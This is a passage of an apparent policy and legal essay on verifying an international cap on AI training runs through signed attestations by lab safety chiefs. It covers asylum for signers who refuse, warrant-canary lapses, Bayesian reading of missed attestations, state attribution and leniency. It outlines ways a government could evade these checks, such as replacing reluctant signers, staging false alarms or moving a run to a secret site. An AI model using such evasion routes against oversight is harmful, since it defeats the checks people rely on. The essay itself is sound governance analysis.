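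The obvious comparison for a chief who gets out is a soldier who refuses to fight. Under the handbook of the UN refugee agency, UNHCR, disagreeing with a government about the political justification for a military action is not enough to qualify a soldier for refugee status. But if the international community has condemned that type of action as contrary to basic rules of human conduct, punishment for desertion could in itself count as persecution.

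The EU's Court of Justice considered a similar rule in *Shepherd* (2015). Andre Shepherd, an American helicopter mechanic stationed in Germany, had deserted in 2007 to avoid returning to Iraq. EU law protects people who face punishment for refusing military service that would involve war crimes or certain other grave acts. The court held that this could cover support staff as well as combat troops, but only if it was reasonably likely that the applicant's work would give indispensable support to war crimes, and if desertion was the only way to avoid taking part. An applicant who had not tried an available procedure for conscientious objectors would normally fail. A German court rejected Shepherd's claim the following year.

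The safety chief would probably fail under this rule too, because signing a form is not military service and an illegal training run is not a war crime. Even if almost every country had joined a treaty banning such runs, the run would only breach that treaty.

An officer has a better argument based on political opinion. In *Grava v. INS* (2000), an American appeals court accepted that retaliation against a Filipino customs officer who had exposed corruption could amount to persecution for his political opinion. A Canadian court reached a similar conclusion that year about a Ukrainian businessman who had complained about corrupt officials. A government that detains its safety chief for refusing to deceive other countries could easily regard the refusal as political opposition, and that belief can be enough to make the detention persecution for political opinion.

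The claim then depends largely on the punishment. States may enforce ordinary secrecy laws, so a chief who faced a fair trial and a short sentence might not qualify as a refugee, but one who faced years of detention without trial would have a strong claim. Under UNHCR's handbook, severe punishment for leaving without permission can also support a claim if the person left for one of the convention's reasons. This would help a chief who had evaded an exit ban.

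The 2025 agreement suggests that the Refugee Convention may need an amendment or a supplementary agreement to cover AI whistleblowers. Amending the convention would be slow. It would be simpler for the parties to promise residence to any listed signer who feared punishment for refusing, whether or not they met the definition of a refugee.

### False claims and reprisals abroad

Generous offers attract people with invented stories. Rafid al-Janabi, an Iraqi engineer codenamed Curveball, sought asylum in Germany in 1999 and described mobile biological weapons laboratories that did not exist. The United States used his account in its case for war in 2003, and he later admitted making it up. American officials often cited Kamel's defection without mentioning his statement that the weapons were gone.

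A programme limited to listed signers could easily exclude impostors, because the agency would already know each signer's name and job. A real signer could still lie to obtain residence, or because the home state had sent them to mislead inspectors. Baker and colleagues suggest paying financial rewards only when someone can independently confirm the allegation. That condition would be too harsh for asylum, since confirmation might take years and require access that the home state refuses. Signers should receive temporary protection immediately, and any reward only once there is evidence.

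Leaving also doesn't put a person entirely beyond the state's reach. Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at Israel's nuclear centre, described its weapons work to a British newspaper in 1986. Israeli agents lured him from London to Rome, drugged him and took him to Israel, where a court sentenced him to 18 years in prison. In 2018 Russian military intelligence officers poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former colleague who had spied for Britain, in the English city where he had settled after a prisoner exchange. A host country would need to protect the person for years, and it can't protect relatives who stayed behind.

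### Who would accept the offer

The officer best placed to leave is one with a reason to travel and skills that are useful elsewhere. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected in October 1989 during a business trip to Paris. AI engineers can find work abroad more easily than he could, but China's approval system is designed to control this kind of trip. Bloomberg suggested that Chinese specialists with international ambitions might now have to decide early in their careers whether to stay or leave. If the most mobile people leave before they become senior, fewer future signers would accept an exit offer.

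Loyalists would not use it, and neither would many opponents of the run who have dependent relatives or regard defection as treason. Signers in countries with reliable courts would seldom need it. That leaves a fairly small group, which the government would try to keep away from the run.

Governments would also suspect that the offer was a way to recruit their best engineers. The 2025 agreement notes that paying whistleblowers could look like paying people to defect. One remedy would be to resettle signers in countries without leading AI labs and bar the rival from hiring them for several years. This would make the offer less attractive to opportunists, but also to some honest signers.

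The agreement could make travel routine rather than arrange it only when someone asks for help. Every signer would sign the quarterly form at the agency's office in a neutral country, and close relatives would come too once a year. A chief who wanted to stay abroad could then just not fly home. Because the trips would be compulsory, like some exit interviews, nobody would look disloyal for going. China's current restrictions on executives' families would conflict with this rule, and the United States might object to sending people who know its secrets abroad four times a year.

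## What a missing or changed attestation can reveal

An attestation might deter a government through more than the threat of punishment, which was the only mechanism the sceptic assumed. The government might also worry about what its rival would learn from a lapse, meaning an expected attestation that is late, incomplete or missing. For example, if a safety chief resigns or flees, the next attestation will lack their signature.

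### Warrant canaries

American internet companies have tried something similar against their own government. The FBI can demand customer records by sending a national security letter, which needs no judge's approval in advance and often comes with an order to keep it secret. A warrant canary is a regular statement that a company has received no such demand. When one arrives, the company stops making the statement and leaves its readers to guess why. The name comes from the birds that warned coal miners of carbon monoxide, as EFF's *What is a warrant canary?* explains. (EFF is the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group.)

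Apple's *Report on Government Information Requests* (2013) included an early example, a statement that the company had never received an order under Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which the government had used to collect phone records in bulk. Apple stopped publishing the statement in September 2014, and some observers concluded that the company had received an order. Wexler (2014), in *Warrant Canaries and Disclosure by Design*, thought this was probably a false alarm, because Apple had changed the format of its reports.

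The lapse at Reddit, a discussion site, was harder to dismiss. In January 2015 the company said it had never received a national security letter or any other classified request for user information. Its next report, in March 2016, omitted that statement. *How Reddit Strongly Hinted It Received a Secret Surveillance Order* (Meyer, 2016) reports that chief executive Steve Huffman told users he had been "advised not to say anything one way or the other".

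Users could infer little more than that a request had probably arrived, and it might have concerned one account or millions. Just Security's *Bye-Bye Birdie* added that, under the government's rules, a company that has received one type of national security request can't say it has received none of another type, so the lapse didn't identify the type. The article quoted the security expert Bruce Schneier, who asked "now what?" and couldn't think of anything useful to do.

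EFF and four partners ran Canary Watch, a project that monitored these statements for changes. Its list grew from 11 canaries to almost 70 in about a year. The partners closed it in 2016, saying it had achieved its goals, but EFF's closing statement also described "numerous false alarms". Companies updated their canaries days or weeks late, reworded them slightly or moved them to another address. Some canaries vanished and then came back unchanged. Almost every canary had its own format, which made automatic monitoring difficult.

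Pinterest's canary was easier to interpret. From 2013, its quarterly reports listed 0 national security requests. In 2015 it switched to half-yearly reports and a range of 0 to 249, a format the law offers to companies that have received a request. A company that had received none could have kept reporting 0. By contrast, when the data storage company SpiderOak's canary disappeared in 2018, the company said it had only changed the statement. Schneier (2018), in *SpiderOak's Warrant Canary Died*, replied that either SpiderOak had received a letter and had to pretend otherwise, or it had misunderstood how canaries work, and that nobody knew which.

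Attestations under a treaty should produce fewer false alarms than voluntary canaries. A company can drop a canary because a lawyer dislikes it or because someone has redesigned the website. A lab required to sign every quarter would have far fewer innocent reasons to stop.

### Silence and lies in American law

Warrant canaries rely on the idea that a government can more easily order people to keep quiet than to lie. The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits compelled speech. In 1977, for example, the Supreme Court ruled that New Hampshire could not make drivers display the motto "Live Free or Die" on their licence plates. Courts have sometimes upheld compelled commercial statements, such as health warnings on cigarettes, but EFF points out that courts have tended to require that the statements be true. A government might therefore be allowed to make a safety chief sign a true attestation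 but not a false one.

No American court is known to have decided whether the government can force a company to keep publishing a canary that has become false. Wexler argued that such an order should face strict scrutiny, which would require the government to prove that the order was narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. The government already lets some companies report their requests in ranges, which is less drastic than forcing them to lie. But Wexler also recognised that a range might not hide a jump from zero requests to one, and that judges who had upheld a secrecy order under strict scrutiny would probably uphold a forced lie too. Moxie Marlinspike, co-creator of the messaging app Signal, was more pessimistic. Every lawyer he had asked thought that removing a canary would probably have the same legal consequences as openly announcing a secret order.

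The closest test was a 2014 lawsuit in which Twitter sought the right to publish the exact number of national security requests it received, including zero. In *Twitter, Inc. v. Garland* (2023), the court applied strict scrutiny, in an opinion by Judge Bress, and still ruled for the government. Companies under a secrecy order may report only ranges that start at zero and span at least 100. The court accepted that more precise figures would show adversaries which services to avoid. It relied mainly on classified evidence, which the government had refused to show Twitter's lawyer even after he passed a background check. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

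The ruling upheld a ban on speaking, so it leaves open whether the government can compel a lie. But it suggests that an American safety chief who asked a court for protection would face secret evidence and judges inclined to defer on national security. A civil servant would have an even weaker case, because the Supreme Court held in *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006) that the First Amendment does not protect public employees from discipline for statements they make as part of their job.

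A lawsuit also takes time. EFF advises companies to publish a canary at least a few months after the period it covers, so that a court can rule first. The safety chief has a week. A longer deadline would help a chief who could go to court, but it would also give the government more time to find another signer.

### Bans on saying that nothing has happened

Under a 2015 Australian federal law, anyone who discloses the "existence or non-existence" of a journalist information warrant faces up to two years in prison. These warrants let agencies search communications records for a journalist's source. A company that has received no such warrant can't say so, which prevents it from starting a canary. The offence covers only this type of warrant, but the Open University's *Resisting Access Requests* warns that silently removing a canary may be illegal for several types of Australian warrant.

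Another Australian law treats lying differently from concealment. The Australian Government's *Telecommunications Act 1997* (2023) lists the kinds of help that agencies may request from communications companies. One is helping to conceal covert operations, but this does not include making false or misleading statements. The exclusion is weaker than a ban on requesting lies, since agencies can also request voluntary help that isn't on the list.

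A government planning a hidden training run could copy the 2015 offence and forbid anyone to say whether a lab had done one. Honest labs would then have to stop signing too, so the other parties could infer nothing from one lab's silence. But they would notice if every lab in a country stopped at once, and the agreement could treat passing such a law as a breach in itself.

Where courts don't restrain the government, the legal difference between compelling silence and compelling a lie doesn't matter, because the government can enforce either order just as easily. It still needs a person to sign the false attestation, and that person might refuse, escape or break down. How often this happens depends mostly on how dangerous it is to refuse, so a lapse is least likely where the danger is greatest.

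### How much a lapse should change the rival's mind

Suppose that before a form is due, the rival sees a 5% chance that the state has ordered a hidden run at the lab. The chance of a lapse is 40% if the state has ordered one and 2% if it hasn't, because people still fall ill and miss deadlines. All three figures are assumptions.

In 1,000 such cases, the state would have ordered a run in 50, and 20 of those would produce a lapse. The other 950 would produce 19 lapses. The probability of a hidden run after a lapse is therefore 20 in 39, or about 51%. Of the 961 forms that arrived properly, 30 would come from cases with a hidden run, so a renewed signature lowers the probability only from 5% to about 3%.

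Suppose p is the probability of an order before the form is due, a is the chance of a lapse with an order, and b is the chance of a lapse without one. The probability of an order given a lapse is then pa / (pa + (1 − p)b). The table keeps p at 5% and varies a and b.

| Chance of a lapse with an order (a) | Chance of a lapse without one (b) | Probability of an order after a lapse | Probability after a renewal |
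|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2% | 51% | 3% |
| 10% | 2% | 21% | 5% |
| 2% | 2% | 5% | 5% |
| 40% | 20% | 10% | 4% |
| 40% | 0.2% | 91% | 3% |

A state that can compel renewal makes a coerced chief less likely to miss a deadline. Once a coerced chief is no more likely to miss one than an honest chief, the rival learns nothing from whether the attestation is renewed on time. If honest labs miss one deadline in five, as some publishers of warrant canaries might have, nine out of ten missed deadlines are false alarms.

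A long run of signatures is also less reassuring than it would be if each were independent, because a chief who has signed one false form will probably sign the next. Suppose the initial probability of an order is 5%, and a chief under an order has a 40% chance of letting the attestation lapse. If each renewal were an independent decision, four in a row would cut the probability of an order to 0.7%. If the first decision determines the rest, the probability would fall only to about 3%.

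A government that expects a lapse to bring inspectors will try to prevent one, most simply by replacing a reluctant signer in advance. The agency should therefore treat an unexplained change of signer as a lapse. The government could also create false alarms, for example by making all its labs file late in the same quarter. That would hide which lab had the reluctant signer, but it would look suspicious without a convincing excuse.

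### Designing the form

Treaty designers could improve b, the rate of innocent lapses, more easily than the other figures. They could set the same four filing dates every year, name deputies who sign if the chief is ill, and allow a short grace period for technical faults. If these measures cut innocent lapses from 2% to 0.2%, a lapse would raise the probability of a hidden run to 91% instead of 51%.

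The wording should also be identical on every form, so that nobody has to interpret small changes. It could consist of separate sentences, any of which the chief could strike out without giving a reason. In the first, the chief might deny any training above the cap. In the second, the chief might state that they had seen the records of every cluster, and in the third, that nobody had ordered them to conceal anything. Unlike Reddit's users, who couldn't tell what kind of request had arrived, inspectors who saw the second sentence struck out would know to start with the records.

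A visible lapse also shows the security service who has refused. Private confirmation would give the chief some protection. The chief would sign the public form on time, then meet inspectors alone to confirm or withdraw it. The agreement would have to exempt a chief who withdrew the statement from the penalty for signing it, and every signer would have to attend such a meeting, as with the exit interviews.

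The inspection that followed a withdrawal could still expose the chief. Suppose the government thinks there is a 40% chance that its chief will talk. If inspectors always visit after a withdrawal and otherwise visit one lab in ten at random each quarter, the government's estimate rises to 87% when they arrive. If they visit half of all labs at random, it rises only to 57%. In a country with ten labs, that would mean about 20 random inspections a year, which is a lot to protect one person. Waiting a few weeks before the visit would also help hide the connection, but the run would continue in the meantime.

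### Responding to a lapse

Schneier's "now what?" had no answer because nobody had agreed in advance what should happen if a canary went missing. An AI agreement could set a timetable. The agency might ask for an explanation within two days, interview the chief in private within a week, and, unless the interview had settled the matter, inspect the lab's chips and power records within two weeks. The interview should come early because a chief who has refused to sign may soon be hard to find.

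The response to a lapse has to be mild enough to use on honest labs. If ten labs each file four forms a year and 2% of the forms lapse innocently, a country would have almost one false alarm a year. In the main example, a presumption of violation based on a lapse alone would be wrong about half the time, so a lapse can justify an inspection but not sanctions.

An automatic inspection could deter the government without threatening the signer. If a hidden run has a 40% chance of causing a lapse, and inspectors then have a 50% chance of finding it, the government faces a 20% risk of exposure from the first form alone. That risk largely disappears if the government moves the run to a secret site the chief doesn't know about, or finds a chief who is sure to sign.

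The home state must not have a veto over the inspection, which the 2025 agreement by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues would give both the United States and China. A state could still turn inspectors away at the gate, but its refusal would be evidence too. If a state hiding a run would refuse 70% of the time and an honest one 10% of the time, a refusal after a lapse would raise the probability of a hidden run from 51% to 88%. That would make it much easier to defend the presumption of a violation that Baker and colleagues propose for uncooperative states.

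## What a false attestation proves about the state

While a missing signature can warn the rival before anyone has found a hidden run, a false attestation becomes useful after inspectors have found the run and other governments must decide what kind of violation it was. Even if the attestation deterred nobody, it can stop the home state from passing the run off as a mistake.

### Ruling out a mistake

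A lab can exceed a cap by accident, for example if its engineers miscount the operations or count as two runs what the agreement treats as one. Suppose inspectors find a run above the cap and, before looking at the forms, think there is a 60% chance it was deliberate and a 40% chance it was an honest mistake.

If the safety chief's form states only that the lab complied, a signature is almost no evidence of whether the breach was deliberate. A lab that had made a mistake would certainly have signed the form, and a cheating lab would have signed it perhaps nine times in ten. The signature therefore slightly lowers the chance that the breach was deliberate, from about 60% to 57%.

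Now suppose the form lists every cluster and the largest run on each, and the chief reported the cluster in question as idle. A cheating lab would again report this nine times in ten. A lab that had miscounted would normally have listed the run with too low a figure, and might have called the cluster idle one time in 20. The chance that the breach was deliberate rises to 96%. These figures are assumptions, but a denial is generally good evidence of deceit only if an honest person would have been unlikely to make it.

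A specific false number can also reveal a motive. In 1992 Iraq declared that it had destroyed 89 banned missiles the summer before, but the real number was 83, according to the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995). Claiming six extra missiles helped Iraq hide undeclared tests and its production of its own engines, so the inspectors concluded that Iraq had inflated the figure on purpose.

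### Iraq's and Syria's declarations

The governments of Iraq and Syria made their weapons declarations themselves, so nobody had to prove that the state was behind them. These cases are therefore a good guide to telling lies from errors, but they help little in determining whether a state was behind a lab's lie.

From 1991 the Security Council required Iraq to give UN inspectors a "full, final and complete disclosure" of its banned weapons programmes. For four years Iraq insisted it had done only limited research on biological weapons. On 1 July 1995 it admitted producing biological agents but denied putting them into weapons, and on 4 August it repeated the denial in a disclosure that it called full, final and complete. Hussein Kamel fled three days later. On 17 August Iraq admitted filling 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads. Officials could hardly have overlooked 191 biological weapons when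 inspectors were asking about them.

The inspectors also noticed that until Kamel fled, Iraq had mostly admitted only what they could already prove. An AI agency should therefore collect signed answers before revealing what it knows. If the safety chief denies that a data centre exists after inspectors have photographed it, the denial is much stronger evidence than one made before anybody had looked.

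Iraq kept replacing its disclosures. The United Nations (1998) reported that by July 1998 experts were assessing the biological disclosure for the fourth time in 18 months. Inspectors still could not verify it in January 1999.

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 to avert American air strikes. Its declaration was partly true, and inspectors verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities on it. But by October 2024 Syria had amended the declaration 20 times, according to SNHR, the Syrian human rights network that Abdulghany directs. OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) recorded that by May 2026 inspectors had resolved only seven of the 26 issues they had raised. The amendments made deceit harder to prove, because the government could present each omission as an oversight.

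The evidence became much stronger after Assad fell. In May 2026 inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, including rockets of the type used in the 2013 attack on Ghouta. UN Geneva's *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026) quotes the British delegate as calling the finds further proof that Assad had tried to "actively deceive the international community". Russia's delegate questioned how quickly the OPCW seemed to be assigning blame. Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026) reports that OPCW teams verified the destruction of 42 of the bombs in August.

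Syria's new government can't give a complete account either. Flatoff (2026) reports in *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* that the government's ambassador to the OPCW, Mohamad Katoub, doubts that a fully accurate declaration is possible, partly because Israel has bombed weapons sites. At a site near Aleppo, 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared, and the army is investigating. The gaps themselves look much like Assad's. The main reason to interpret them more charitably is that the new government has handed over more than 60,000 pages of documents and helped inspectors visit sites.

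An AI agreement should therefore let labs correct their forms, but not for a decade. It could allow corrections without penalty for 60 days, and then hold the lab to what its chief had signed.

### From the signer's lie to the state's order

Proof that the safety chief lied doesn't prove that the government ordered the lie. The lab's owners might have hidden the run from the government too. Several kinds of evidence could connect the lie to the government.

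| Evidence | Why it points to the state | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A written or recorded order | It names the official who gave the instruction | A forgery, or an official acting alone |
| Public money, chips or electricity for the run | A lab could hardly obtain them in secret without official help | An ordinary subsidy that the lab diverted |
| Secrecy markings or state guards | Only the government can classify the work | Lawful defence work at the same site |
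| The same odd excuse from competing labs | Someone probably gave them a script | A shared law firm or trade association |
| Testimony from the signer or an official | A witness can describe who gave the order and how | A witness who wants leniency |

A careful government leaves few written orders. In the summer of 1991 a "high authority" told the directors of Iraq's weapons sites to pack up their important documents. Security officials then collected the boxes without written orders or receipts. Iraq admitted this only after inspectors had the documents.

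Similar wording in different labs' attestations may not mean they had a common author, because every lab signs the same form. Only the parts that labs write themselves, such as explanations for missing records, can reveal one.

The resources used in a violation are harder to disguise. A safety chief can lie alone but can't alone supply a secret data centre with as much electricity as a town uses. In the *Corfu Channel* case (1949), the International Court of Justice considered a similar inference after British warships hit mines in Albanian waters. Britain could not investigate freely on Albania's territory, so the court let it rely more heavily on circumstantial evidence, provided that this left no room for reasonable doubt. The court never established who had laid the mines, but held Albania responsible because it must have known about them and had given no warning.

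### When a private lab's lie is the state's

The rules for attributing conduct to a state are in the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001). They are not a treaty, but the International Court of Justice has treated the most important of them as customary law. Four of the rules could apply to a private lab.

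Under article 4, the conduct of ministries, armies and other state organs is always the state's. A private lab is not an organ, but the ministry that orders the run is one. If the rival can prove the ministry gave the order, it doesn't need to show that the chief was acting for the state, because the order is the state's act.

Under article 5, a private body's conduct is the state's if the law has empowered the body to exercise governmental authority and it was doing so at the time. Filling in a compliance form wouldn't ordinarily count as exercising that authority. An agreement could change that by requiring each state party to pass a law under which signers report on the state's behalf. The state would then be responsible for a false form even if the chief had disobeyed instructions, since article 7 covers people who exceed their authority. But the same law would strengthen the chief's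 claim to functional immunity, so it should come with an express waiver of that immunity.

The rule on instructions, direction or control (article 8) fits the hidden run best, but it can be hard to satisfy. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the court found that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the Contra rebels. It still did not attribute their abuses to the United States, because there was no proof that the United States had effective control of the operations in which they occurred. By that standard, subsidising a lab would not be enough to attribute its hidden run to the state. The rival would need evidence that officials had instructed the lab to do the run or had controlled the run.

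**Later adoption (article 11).** A state becomes responsible for private conduct that it acknowledges and adopts as its own. After Iranian militants seized the US embassy in Tehran in 1979, the court held that the occupation became Iran's act once the country's leaders endorsed it and decided to keep the hostages. A government that learned of a rogue run and gave the model to its army would be in a similar position. Praising the engineers probably wouldn't be enough. If the state claimed immunity for the chief, it might also concede that the signature was its own, as *Djibouti v. France* suggests.

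Treaty drafters can avoid much of this difficulty. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 makes states responsible for their national activities in space, including those of private companies. If an AI agreement used the same rule, a run above the cap would be a breach by the state, no matter who ordered it. The false attestation would then matter mainly as evidence of bad faith.

### What a material breach permits

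Article 60 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969* counts the violation of a provision essential to a treaty's object or purpose as a material breach. A deliberate run above the cap would plainly qualify, and because the definition doesn't require intent, even an accidental one might. In practice, governments would probably respond much more mildly to an accident, but a specific false denial makes an accident hard to believe.

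If the agreement has only two parties, the victim may end it or suspend it in whole or in part. If it has more, the other parties can agree unanimously to end or suspend it, either between themselves and the violator or for everyone. A party specially affected by the breach can suspend the agreement between itself and the violator. Any other party can suspend its own obligations if the breach radically changes everyone's position, and arms control is the standard example. A cap on training would surely count too, because a state that stays under the cap while a rival breaks it falls further behind with every run.

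The Vienna Convention normally gives the accused state at least three months to object, and the state might finish the run in that time. The United States has never ratified the convention, though it accepts much of it as customary law. An AI agreement should therefore set its own timetable. It could also allow a response that doesn't end the agreement, such as letting the other parties do one run of the same size.

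The chemical weapons treaty allows a milder response. In July 2020 the OPCW's Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons and correct its declaration. Syria did neither, and in April 2021 the treaty's members suspended several of its rights, including its vote. Assad still did not disclose the hidden bombs. The members restored Syria's voting rights on 9 July 2026, as Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026) reported.

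### The warning from Iraq in 2003

Iraq also shows how a record of lying can mislead the people who were lied to. In 1991 it destroyed many of its weapons without inspectors present, and it kept too little evidence to prove this later. Because Iraq had lied repeatedly, other governments assumed that whatever it couldn't account for still existed.

Resolution 1441 let inspectors interview Iraqis abroad. It also provided that false statements or omissions in Iraq's next declaration, together with any failure to cooperate, would be a further material breach. Iraq answered few of the inspectors' old questions in that declaration. On 5 February 2003, US Secretary of State Colin Powell told the Security Council that Saddam Hussein was determined to keep his weapons of mass destruction and make more.

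Nine days later Blix (2003), in *Briefing of the Security Council, 14 February 2003*, cited an Iraqi document that seemed to leave about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent unaccounted for. He warned the Council not to assume that Iraq still had the chemicals, though he did not rule it out. The United States and Britain invaded the next month, arguing that Iraq's breaches had revived an earlier authorisation to use force, but the stockpiles did not exist.

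The governments that invaded Iraq mistook a declaration they could not verify for one they had proved false. A safety chief who lied last year may be telling the truth now, and a log may be missing even though there was no secret training run. The earlier lie justifies closer inspection, but inspectors still have to find the run. Honest labs also need a way to prove that they did not carry one out, so the agreement should require labs to keep logs for years and give inspectors a list of the people who ran each cluster. Iraq handed over a similar list only two days before Blix's briefing, naming 83 people who had taken part in destroying its chemical weapons.

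### Blaming one employee

A government caught with a hidden run might say that the safety chief had deceived it too. The attestation makes this easier by supplying a name to blame. When Iraq blamed Kamel for its concealment, it claimed that he had told technical staff to keep his orders from senior colleagues. This excuse had no legal value, because Kamel was a senior official and Iraq was responsible for his conduct even if he had acted on his own. The excuse would be much stronger for a private safety chief, because a state is not automatically responsible for a private person's conduct.

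The agreement could require the minister responsible for the lab to sign each form as well. The government could still claim that the chief had deceived the minister, but it would have to explain how the ministry had missed the electricity, chips and money used in the run. The agency could test that claim by asking to interview the chief abroad and inspect the site immediately. A deceived government would have good reason to agree, so one that instead kept the chief in a cell and offered a televised confession would look as if it were protecting itself. But some governments routinely jail suspects and refuse foreign access, so a refusal would not prove that the claim was false.

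### A state that expects exposure

A government might not care whether anyone can prove its bad faith. If it expects the hidden run to give it a decisive lead within six months, the attestation only has to be believed until then. Evidence that emerges later may have mainly historical value.

This objection is right about a government that plans to abandon the agreement soon. It is weaker for one that wants to keep cheating while its rivals obey, because exposure would release those rivals from the cap. Proof of deceit can also persuade neutral countries to join sanctions or stop selling chips. It won't persuade everyone, since Russia was still casting doubt on the OPCW after inspectors had found Assad's bombs.

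Syria analyst Nanar Hawach told Arab News, in *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria*, that accountability in Syria was advancing because it now served Syrian interests, "not because outside enforcement finally worked".

### The signer as a witness

The safety chief who signed the false attestation may be the best witness against the government, because they can describe the unwritten order. A chief who signed to stop a brother's torture mainly needs protection, since duress may already be a full defence. A chief who feared only prison has no such defence, and may stay silent unless the other parties offer leniency.

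Leniency would have to cover the travel ban as well as the prison sentence, because a witness against the home state needs another country to live in. A chief who was certain of receiving it would face no foreign penalty. In the earlier example, that penalty was equivalent to 131 days in prison, and the penalty for refusing to sign was equivalent to 548. The chief would refuse to sign only if lying felt as bad as 417 days in prison, or 548 with leniency. Few people are likely to have an aversion to lying that falls between those figures, so leniency would reduce deterrence only slightly.

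Certain leniency would weaken deterrence much more where deterrence was nearly working. In the earlier variant, with likelier exposure and a lower risk of detention, a chief would refuse to sign if he or she minded lying at least as much as 12 days in prison. Certain leniency would raise that threshold to 274 days, and many people who would have refused might decide to sign now and confess later.

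The agreement could limit this loss by promising full leniency only to signers who come forward before inspectors find the run, and a reduced sentence to those who talk afterwards. A chief who signed and waited to see what happened would then still risk some punishment, unless it had been unsafe to speak earlier.

Competition law uses a similar rule. Since 1993 the US Justice Department has given automatic immunity to the first company in a price-fixing cartel that confesses before an investigation begins, if it meets certain conditions. The department has said that applications rose from about one a year to more than one a month. Each member of a cartel has to worry that another will confess first, and people hiding a training run might have the same worry. But unlike a price-fixer, a signer who called a lawyer would risk being investigated by the security service, so the offer probably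 wouldn't mean much until the signer was abroad.

Juries and governments may also distrust a witness who has something to gain. Insiders' testimony was not enough to convict Scrushy. The agency should therefore make leniency depend on details inspectors can check, such as the location of the data centre or the account that paid for its electricity. It shouldn't require the chief to name a minister. A chief who had dealt with only one security officer would be tempted to guess, and a wrong guess could start a crisis between two governments.
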